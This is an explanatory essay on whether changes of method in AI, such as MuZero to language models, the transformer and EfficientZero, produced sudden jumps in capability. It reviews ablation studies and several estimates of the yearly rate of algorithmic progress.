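But he also attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up training. A laboratory that adopts a new paradigm in 2030 will already have the computers and could use them to train a very large model almost immediately. Brundage imagined the same situation for Go, with the method arriving after the hardware and the first full-sized attempt covering years of progress. Tests on small models would give some warning, unless the method's advantage is barely visible at that scale.

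## From MuZero to language models: did the largest recent change of method cause a jump?

AI research has changed paradigm once since AlphaGo Zero. In 2019 many of the best-known systems learned by playing games, but by 2023 most of the attention and money had moved to language models. If paradigm changes tend to cause jumps in capability, we might find one in those years.

### A program that learns the rules itself

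AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise a finished game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that searches without the rules. MuZero learns its own model of a game by playing it, and uses that model to plan.

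The model has three parts. The representation function h turns what the program has observed, such as the last 32 screens of a video game, into a block of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the expected reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action (the policy) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the value).

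s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

To choose an action, MuZero applies h to its observations and then runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's, except that g replaces the rules. The search uses 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in video games. MuZero then plays the chosen action and stores what really happened.

Training picks a stretch of stored play, applies h to the observations at its start, and then applies g five times with the actions that the program actually took. At each step it compares the model's predictions with three targets, and adjusts all the parameters θ together to reduce

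Σₖ [ loss(u, r) + loss(z, v) + loss(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖².

The reward target u is the reward the program received. As in AlphaGo Zero, the policy target π is the search's probabilities and, in board games, the value target z is the final result. Video games can go on for half an hour, so there z adds up the next ten rewards and the search's estimate ν of everything after them:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν.

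The factor γ is 0.997, so later points count slightly less. If the program scores 10 points on the third step and the search estimates the value of the situation after ten steps at 200, the target is 10 × 0.997² + 200 × 0.997¹⁰, or about 204. None of the targets requires the hidden state to resemble the screen, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari games, using a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. Its median score was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best program, which learned without a model of the game. So a very different method scored only about 6% higher. The larger advance was that one method could now play both board games and video games, which had previously needed different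 kinds of program.

Each game still needed its own network, trained separately. MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. The human tester scored 4,753. The method doesn't directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero also used 20 billion frames per Atari game, which amounts to more than ten years of continuous play. A variant that went back over old games with its improved network needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, but its median score was 731%.

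### Learning from text

A language model learns from passages that people have already written. It reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "Paris is the capital of France" and the model gave "France" a probability of 20%, the penalty for that token is 1.6. At 80% it would be 0.2. To produce text, the model picks a token according to its own probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

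MuZero uses its predictions to decide what to do, whereas a language model's predictions are its output. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the sequel to the essay on sudden progress, Byrnes (2025) considers turning predictions directly into output a strange mechanism with no equivalent in people. Someone who sees a person take up skateboarding may want to try it if they admire that person, or be put off if they despise them. A model trained only on text has no such preference. If a user asks it for the largest island in Indonesia, it may continue with more quiz questions, because such questions often appear in lists.

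| | MuZero | A language model trained only on text |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Its own play and the rewards it gets | Text that people wrote |
| What one trained network can do | Play one game, usually far better than a person | Continue text on almost any subject, including questions, stories and code |
| Where it stops | At other games, at games where it never finds a reward, and at anything outside games | It gets no feedback on whether its output works, and it stops learning when training ends |

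Some language models seem to form an internal model of the situation the text describes. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used this representation to choose moves. In another study, a model gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but the map implicit in its activity contained impossible routes. MuZero's training rewards a model of the game that is useful for planning, while a language model's training rewards an internal model only to the extent that it helps predict text.

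### How attention moved

Before 2017, according to Transformer, Google had committed its AI research to reinforcement learning, and DeepMind's most celebrated work was on agents that learned by trial and error. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of the best StarCraft II players, and MuZero followed in November. But OpenAI had already announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February of that year. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion. ChatGPT brought language models to the public in late 2022, and Google's laboratories hurried to catch up. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, later played a central part in building Google's Gemini language models.

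In his February 2026 conversation with Liron, Byrnes called the reinforcement learning branch of AI "kind of a forgotten backwater". He meant agents like MuZero rather than reinforcement learning in general, which language model developers used a lot by then.

### Looking for a break in the record

No test usefully compares MuZero and GPT-3. MuZero can only output moves, so it would fail any language test, and OpenAI didn't build GPT-3 to play Go. Comparing them by effective compute doesn't work either, because MuZero couldn't write an essay with any amount of compute.

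Language benchmarks cover only the language-model side of the change. The best systems on them before GPT-3 were smaller language models, and MuZero never held a record that a language model could break. The two paradigms also overlapped, since GPT-2 appeared nine months before MuZero. Researchers and investors could speed up progress on these benchmarks by switching to language models, but the switch could not by itself put one system far above the last.

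GPT-3 is the most likely place to find a jump in those years, since it had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. But between the two, Google released a model with 11 billion parameters and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion, so GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest earlier model of its kind. Its design was also nearly the same as GPT-2's. If GPT-3 was a jump, it came from a much larger training run, not a better learning algorithm.

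The inputs to the systems show no break either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, says that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown steadily over the past decade, by about four times a year. It attributes the gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Steady inputs don't rule out a sudden gain in ability, but they make it less likely that one went unnoticed.

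A jump is easier to argue for if we measure breadth, the number of different tasks one trained network can do. MuZero's networks could each play one game, and a year later GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. But GPT-2 had already done some of these things badly. As with AlphaZero, nobody had tracked breadth over time, so nobody can say how many years of progress the advance represented.

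### Two meanings of "continuous"

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagreed about this change in 2025. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes recalled Greenblatt saying that he expected AI progress to be continuous. Byrnes asked whether the move from agents like MuZero to language models counted as continuous, and as he remembered it, Greenblatt said yes, because both are machine learning. Byrnes found this "baffling". He thinks the two are wildly different for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its developers intend.

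Greenblatt replied that this did not accurately describe his view. He agreed that the two methods can be very different for alignment, although he expects many of the techniques he works on to transfer from one to the other. He also agreed that researchers had not developed them continuously. He said the MuZero approach turned out not to be very useful for the tasks people cared about, and language models outcompeted it "pretty dramatically". But he denied that the change had caused a huge break in measures of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.

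"Continuous" can describe either the design of the systems or their results. The change in design was abrupt, since nobody turned MuZero into GPT-3 by small modifications, but the best score on each benchmark can keep rising at about the same rate whatever kind of system achieves it. A commenter who agreed with both Byrnes and Greenblatt suggested that they stop using the word, and compared AI to computer chips, which have improved smoothly over the long term despite several changes of design. Greenblatt agreed that dropping the word was a good idea, though he said the word hadn't been a large part of his discussions with Byrnes.

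The distinction removes much of the disagreement about the past. Byrnes's footnote was about safety, and a training method can matter a great deal for safety without affecting benchmark scores. Greenblatt gave no figures for his claim about benchmarks. The claim is probably right, but mainly because MuZero never competed on them. That also makes the change from MuZero to language models a poor precedent, since a future system that learns from experience would have to overtake language models at tasks where they are already very strong.

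Greenblatt had two further reasons to expect no jump next time. The first is that a worse AI of the new kind will come before a fully general one. MuZero's Atari results, however, include very few mediocre scores. It beat the human tester in 51 of the 57 games, often by a huge margin. In five of the other six it scored below 4% on the scale or worse than random play, and in the sixth, Private Eye, it scored 22%. Byrnes expects a learner that doesn't imitate people to be either useless or far better than them, and these results look like that pattern. But they are the scores of finished runs, and a shorter run would have stopped at a lower level in many of the games. Points are also an imperfect measure of skill, since in some games a player who has learned to survive can go on collecting them almost indefinitely.

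His second reason is that a MuZero-like system would probably contain a language model. Developers could, for example, have a language model suggest actions and predict their consequences, use a search to compare them, and train the model on the results. The first version of such a system would start with everything the language model had learned. Developers could then gradually reduce the role of imitation, as DeepMind did between the original AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to use no imitation, so he would not count this combination as an example of it. But if the combination worked, the best existing system would be more capable by the time his paradigm arrived.

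### Back to learning from experience

Several well-known researchers are now trying to reverse the change. In April 2025 Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published an essay called "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they predicted that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, which will eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems. They want agents that predict the consequences of their actions with an internal model of the world, as MuZero does, and that keep adapting for months or years.

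Silver left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in European history. Junhyuk Oh, who will lead its reinforcement learning work, helped develop the method that Schrittwieser and colleagues called perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero. The company has no product, and the publication Transformer doesn't expect one for quite some time.

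Sutton has started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new material tends to lose what it learned before. Sutton considers it "totally curable" with the ideas behind a training method that he and Javed call continual backprop. They aim to build a network with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, but they have not yet done so.

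Other companies have more to show for their work on world models, which learn from video and other observations to predict what will happen next. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants models that predict an abstract summary of a scene and ignore irrelevant detail, much as MuZero's hidden state does. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind from Meta, moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic environments from a description, but an agent can use them for only a few minutes and can do little more than walk and jump. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". These models need much more data to improve, and first-person videos of everyday tasks are harder to collect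 than text.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is the hardest to judge. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had invested $5 billion in the company, but that nobody outside it officially knew what kind of system it was building, how it was training the system or when the system would be ready. That month, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a release might be near. If the headline is right, the company will begin with a kind of language model, although it set out to find something new. It is also the kind of secretive private project that Christiano treats as an exception.

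### Weak first versions

None of these companies has published a system that beats language models across general tasks. The world models fit Greenblatt's expectation well, since people can already try weak early versions and investors are paying to improve them. They also fit Byrnes's account, because he expects early versions to exist and to look unimpressive beside language models. The two disagree about what happens once a new method can do something that language models can't, and no successor has reached that point yet.

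The money does count against Byrnes's picture of a small team with about ten chips. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion between them in two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, so investors are willing to fund research long before it earns anything. Not all of the 29 are looking for a new paradigm, but the ones that are doing so make the field much less neglected than computer Go was before DeepMind. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres, so it could scale up a better method quickly.

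Hybrids have progressed further than the pure alternatives, and the most successful are language models given reinforcement learning after training on text. Byrnes thought this addition contributed little, and illustrated his view with made-up, rough figures for the chance that a model solves a hard mathematical problem: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random parameters, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on people's preferences, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, training on text accounts for about 95% of the improvement in this example. But a user would care more about the rise from 0.1% to 30%, which makes the model 300 times as likely to succeed. Byrnes allows that reinforcement learning may come to matter more as developers do more of it. In that case, language models would gradually become systems that learn from experience, without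 any single training run causing the change.

Another kind of hybrid shows how hard it is to demonstrate an advantage over language models. Unreasonable Labs combines a language model with explicit rules and concepts that the system can manipulate to generate scientific ideas. The company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet structured like a butterfly's wing. When a writer and an editor at the publication Transformer gave the task to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial language model, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

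The large laboratories are also looking for the next paradigm. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, to study new designs, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. The next paradigm may also arrive after general AI, too late to cause a jump to it. Genewein and colleagues discuss changes of paradigm as one of four routes from general AI to superintelligence, alongside greater scale, large groups of cooperating AIs and AI that improves itself. Byrnes doubts that language models will become general AI, but agrees that if they do, they will probably invent the more powerful paradigm themselves.

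## Experiments that measure what a better algorithm is worth

A new record can come from a better method, better data or more compute, and the record alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers run ablations. They train one model with a particular change and one without it, keep everything else the same, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. The ratio of the compute needed without the change to the compute needed with it is the change's compute multiplier.

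Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects more than 200 published results and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That amounts to a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace the gain to particular ideas.

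### What small runs can explain

In one experiment, researchers replaced the modern parts of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones. Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each main calculation, instead of after it, gave a 1.87-fold gain. The modern rule for updating parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler one, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing how the size of the updates shrinks during training made a difference of less than 5%.

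The changes saved less compute together than their separate effects predict. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts at once, the older transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the individual results gives 3.55. They compare this to putting the engine of a 1908 Ford Model T into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. The parts of a learning algorithm are also suited to one another, so removing only one makes the others work less well.

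All the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9 times at this small scale, compared with the kind of network people used before the transformer. For ideas they couldn't easily test, published estimates give further gains of about 2 times for mixtures of experts (networks that use only some of their parts on each token), 3 times for better data and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76 times, which is 290 times too small to explain the 22,000. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a separate set of ablations on a reduced version of GPT-2, in which three popular improvements gave a combined gain of only 3.5 times.

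### An advantage that grows with the run

Most of the missing gain appears only in larger runs. Before 2017, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute C:

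loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A was 86.2 and α was 0.093 for the transformer, compared with 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows.

To find how much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer, we set the two losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute. Divided by the transformer's compute C, it comes to about

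9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.388.

| Transformer's compute | Loss above the 1.9 minimum | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.8 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15 times |
| 10^19 | 1.5 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 220 times |
| 10^22 | 0.8 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3,200 times |

The algorithm is the same in every row, but each tenfold increase in compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The older transformer, with the four parts reverted, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. So the improvement in the exponent came almost entirely from the original switch to the transformer.

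The other scale-dependent improvement corrected how developers divided compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model about 5 times as large, trained on about twice as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla, which outperformed their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, at equal compute. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the better balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but about 18 at 10^24.

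For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the switch to transformers as people first trained them reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements in the estimate contributed 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360. The first two improvements, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain when measured logarithmically. This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

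Those errors could be large. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, notes in his essay for Epoch AI that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale they are meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large scale than transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. There is stronger evidence that the transformer's advantage grows than for how much it grows, because part of the growth falls within the range they tested. The advantage rose from 7.9 times at a loss of 3.4 above the minimum to 29 times at 2.5.

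### If the idea had come late

These results partly support both sides of the argument about jumps. A couple of ideas account for most of the measured progress, so algorithmic progress in language models has been lumpier than Hanson would expect. But the benefit of those ideas arrived gradually, because laboratories took years to build runs large enough to get it. A series of ever larger transformers would show efficiency rising by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer.

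Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer had an advantage of about 77 times over LSTMs at the compute that notable models used in 2017. Greenblatt's threshold of 400 times for a huge jump is based on progress of 20 times a year, and at that pace 77 times is about a year and a half of progress. If everybody had kept scaling up LSTMs and somebody had found the transformer only in 2023, a well-balanced transformer would have had an advantage of about 1,300 times on the first full-sized run. That is 2.4 years of progress at once, which is a huge jump by Greenblatt's definition.

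Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws the same conclusion about future ideas. An algorithm that gives a 3-fold gain today might give a 100-fold gain if researchers find it later, when they have more compute. The large clusters needed to use it immediately would already exist by then.

But the idea has to go unnoticed until then, which is hard to imagine in the case of the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips, and the transformer's advantage was obvious. Forethought argues that if the world still used LSTMs in 2026, even a badly built transformer would stand out, because it might still be 100 times better, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one.

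A new algorithm's advantage would go unnoticed only if the algorithm did no better than existing ones in tests that use little compute. This is possible in principle, since performance curves with different slopes cross somewhere. The fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM cross at around 10^13 operations, and below that the LSTM should do better. The amount of warning we would get therefore depends on how quickly the advantage grows after the crossing.

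If a new algorithm gains on the transformer as fast as the transformer gained on the LSTM, it has to break even with the transformer at about 2 × 10^19 operations to give a gain of 400 times at 10^26. A run of 2 × 10^21 operations would already show a gain of 6 times. Greenblatt's estimate of $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 operations implies that such a run costs about $1,300, so a great many people could discover the advantage. If the advantage instead grew in proportion to compute, the algorithm would break even only at 2.5 × 10^23 operations, and every test that cost less than about $170,000 would make it look worse than the transformer. A large laboratory could easily pay for a bigger test, but it would need a reason to spend the money on an idea that had done worse than the transformer in every smaller one.

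Small tests can also overstate an idea's value. According to the Epoch AI essay, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. In one paper that Forethought cites, filtering out poor training data helped small runs and hurt large ones. So a twofold gain in a small run isn't enough to identify the next transformer among dozens of ideas with similar results. Testing each idea at several sizes helps, because an idea that works better at larger scale should show a growing advantage across the tests. A laboratory that does this carefully would probably see an advance like the transformer coming, but its competitors might not learn of it until the finished model appeared.

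### Why estimates of the yearly rate disagree

Whether a 400-fold gain counts as a jump depends on how many years it would take at the normal rate of algorithmic progress. Published estimates of that rate range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, though much of the disagreement comes from differences in what is being measured.

Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. The estimate covers only training on text, and it measures performance by the loss on fixed collections of text. Better training data help little on this measure, so the estimate mostly leaves out their effect. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time, which Ho concedes is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result substantially in either direction,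 and that the true rate might be as much as 9 times slower.

A later estimate comes from a different measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F as

capability = k × ln F + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, which gave 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, would have raised capability by the same amount, so they conclude that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

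The estimate is very sensitive to k. It is 5 times a year based on Meta's Llama models, 4 based on Llama 2 and 20 based on Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. The formula also uses the same k for every algorithm. If the transformer made k larger, some of the benefit of more compute would appear in b, and a one-off improvement would look like steady progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had too little data to test it.

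The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The analysis takes a level of capability that some model has already reached and tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach it since. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall in compute across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Results for individual levels vary wildly, and one implies 30,000-fold a year. The estimates are high mainly because catching up is easier than leading. A developer that is behind can use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, and the compute that went into the larger model isn't counted. Distillation can't push past the best existing model, so these estimates are weak evidence of how fast the frontier can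 move.

Byrnes gives the lowest figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post he revised in February 2026. He counts only improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as the architecture and the update rule, and excludes the transformer itself and its proper tuning, including the correction that led to Chinchilla. He argues that the remaining improvements have raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes most other progress to better data, longer inputs, software that makes fuller use of the chips, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning for reasoning.

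Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, core algorithms for 5, software for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. The split is a guess, and he says he has never trained a language model. But it shows how the same progress can be reported as a factor of 600 if everything is counted, or 5 if only core algorithms are.

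A critic commented that Gundlach and colleagues, on whom Byrnes relies, had tested only six ideas, while the field has produced more than 40. An update rule called Muon may alone give about a 2-fold gain. A member of Gundlach's team answered that Muon and several of the others fell outside their study period, which ended in 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold after the first round of criticism.

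The critic also noted that Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute and no obvious algorithmic advantage. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Outsiders can't determine whether the data or the algorithm explains the result, because laboratories rarely publish enough detail. The distinction between the two is also sometimes unclear. Another commenter pointed out that AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data, which people regard as an advance in algorithms.

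| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly gain | Time for a 400-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core algorithms since 2018, without the transformer | About 1.3 times | 23 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Ideas they could identify from 2012 to 2023, mostly the transformer | 2.1 times | 8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Everything that lowers the loss on fixed text | 2.8 times | 6 years |
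| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Algorithms and data, on benchmarks | 6 times | 3 years |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16 to 60 times | 1.5 to 2 years |

The last column assumes that each central estimate continues unchanged. The first two rows are the closest comparison for a jump caused by a better learning algorithm. At those rates, a single algorithm that gave a 400-fold gain would equal between 8 and 23 years of algorithmic progress. Overall progress, which also includes compute and data, might produce the same gain in two years. The transformer shows that such an algorithm is possible, though it would be very unusual.

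### KataGo and the distance to the ceiling

Byrnes cares about this history because he and Greenblatt disagree about how inefficient the first working version of a new paradigm would be. Byrnes thinks people working on a given machine learning problem usually get close to the best possible efficiency quickly. He associates this position with Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers, software and data, could nearly match that year's best machine learning within three years.

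If Byrnes's estimate for language models is right, thousands of researchers have improved the core algorithm by less than a factor of 10 in about eight years, which supports his view. But language models are very different from the system he predicts. Self-play programs are a closer comparison, and they suggest much more room for improvement after the first success.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which follows AlphaZero's method with a number of changes. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. This took about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo, or about a fiftieth of the computation.

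Wu then removed the main changes one at a time, in runs of about two days each.

| Change | What it does | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search | Searches deeply on some moves and briefly on the rest, so that the program finishes more games | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration | Makes the search try unusual moves, then drops the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 times |
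| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | Trains it to predict who will own each point at the end, and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 times |
| Knowledge of Go | Adds features such as ladders to the input | 1.55 times |

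Predicting territory helps because the only other feedback on the program's evaluation of a Go game is who won. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, it needs many games to learn that from wins and losses alone, whereas the territory prediction shows the error at that corner.

The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks the true product is larger, because his test runs were short and several of the changes had little effect early in a run but mattered more later. Gundlach and colleagues' result for language models suggests instead that multiplying separate gains exaggerates the total. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from better engineering. The gains may also be specific to Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which builds on KataGo's methods, cautions that the usefulness of these methods depends on the game.

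KataGo counts against the idea that the first successful version is nearly as efficient as possible. DeepMind had some of the best researchers in the field, and AlphaZero's method could still be made much more efficient. But Wu worked out how to do so mostly by himself, within about two years of AlphaZero's first publication, which fits Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. The order of events also favours Greenblatt's account, because organisations with thousands of chips had superhuman programs first and the version that needed far less compute came afterwards. KataGo greatly reduced the compute needed for strong play without making Go programs much stronger than before.

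### EfficientZero and a bet on crowded fields

KataGo still needed 4.2 million games. For tasks in the physical world, a learner has to need less experience as well as less computation. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) made unusual progress on reducing the experience needed in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Their program, EfficientZero, is MuZero with three changes. MuZero's model of the game learns only from rewards, estimated values and search results. The main change in EfficientZero is that the model also learns by comparing the hidden state it predicted with the hidden state it computes from the next real screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, while a reward is a single number that is often zero.

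The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame they will lose the point. The third change corrects for old data by using the current model to re-estimate what would have followed from positions that a weaker version of the program had reached.

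After two hours of play per Atari game, EfficientZero's median score was 109% of a human tester's, and its average was 194%. The previous best average on the same test was a little over a third as high. DQN, the 2015 DeepMind program that made Atari games a standard test, had needed 500 times as much play to reach a median of 96%. Over the nearly seven years between the two results, the experience needed for roughly that score fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is close to the rate at which the compute language models needed for a given loss fell.

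In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether EfficientZero was the kind of leap that Christiano's view rules out. Yudkowsky thought it might be. He considered the line of work behind MuZero the part of AI most relevant to general AI, and DeepMind had invested heavily in it. He also wanted to judge the result by how much more experience the earlier program would have needed to catch up, rather than by how much the score had risen. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it would have needed about 4 times as much.

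Christiano thought the real figure might be higher, but he was willing to work with 4. He guessed that MuZero had been about 2 times better than the best method from a year earlier, which had been about 4 times better than the best from the year before that. Another factor of 4 was therefore not extraordinary. A small academic group, rather than MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little play, with a program that already predicted its own future hidden states. Combining that idea with MuZero's search was an obvious step, but few people had tried it because the search was hard to implement. He allowed that the result might have been a one-in-ten surprise to him, and said that such surprises happen now and then.

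As with AlphaGo, he attributed the gain to neglect of the problem, since hardly anyone earned money from AI that could learn Atari games in two hours. He expected transformative AI to come from a field with far more investment than even language models had in 2021. Yudkowsky replied that the last step before general AI might also come from improving a promising method that few people had worked on for two years.

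So far, the most general systems have come from the crowded field, as Christiano predicted. A fourfold gain in one year is also far below Greenblatt's threshold of 400. But EfficientZero shows that researchers can leave a useful combination of two published ideas untried for a year or more, even in a line of work that a leading laboratory made famous. The more seriously a company takes learning from experience as a route to general AI, the less likely it is to leave such combinations untried.

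## Abilities that appear suddenly while a language model is trained on text

The experiments on algorithms measured language models by their loss, which falls smoothly for most of training. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can suddenly gain one ability without a visible change in its loss. Since 2022 researchers have documented many such gains, some within a single training run and others when comparing smaller models with larger ones. If narrow abilities can appear suddenly, perhaps general ability could too.

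### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table contained division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, as the hours on a clock do after 12. The researchers trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half of this table and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 updates, it got almost every answer right in the half it had seen. It made very little progress on the unseen half for 100,000 updates, but by about the millionth it was nearly perfect there too. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

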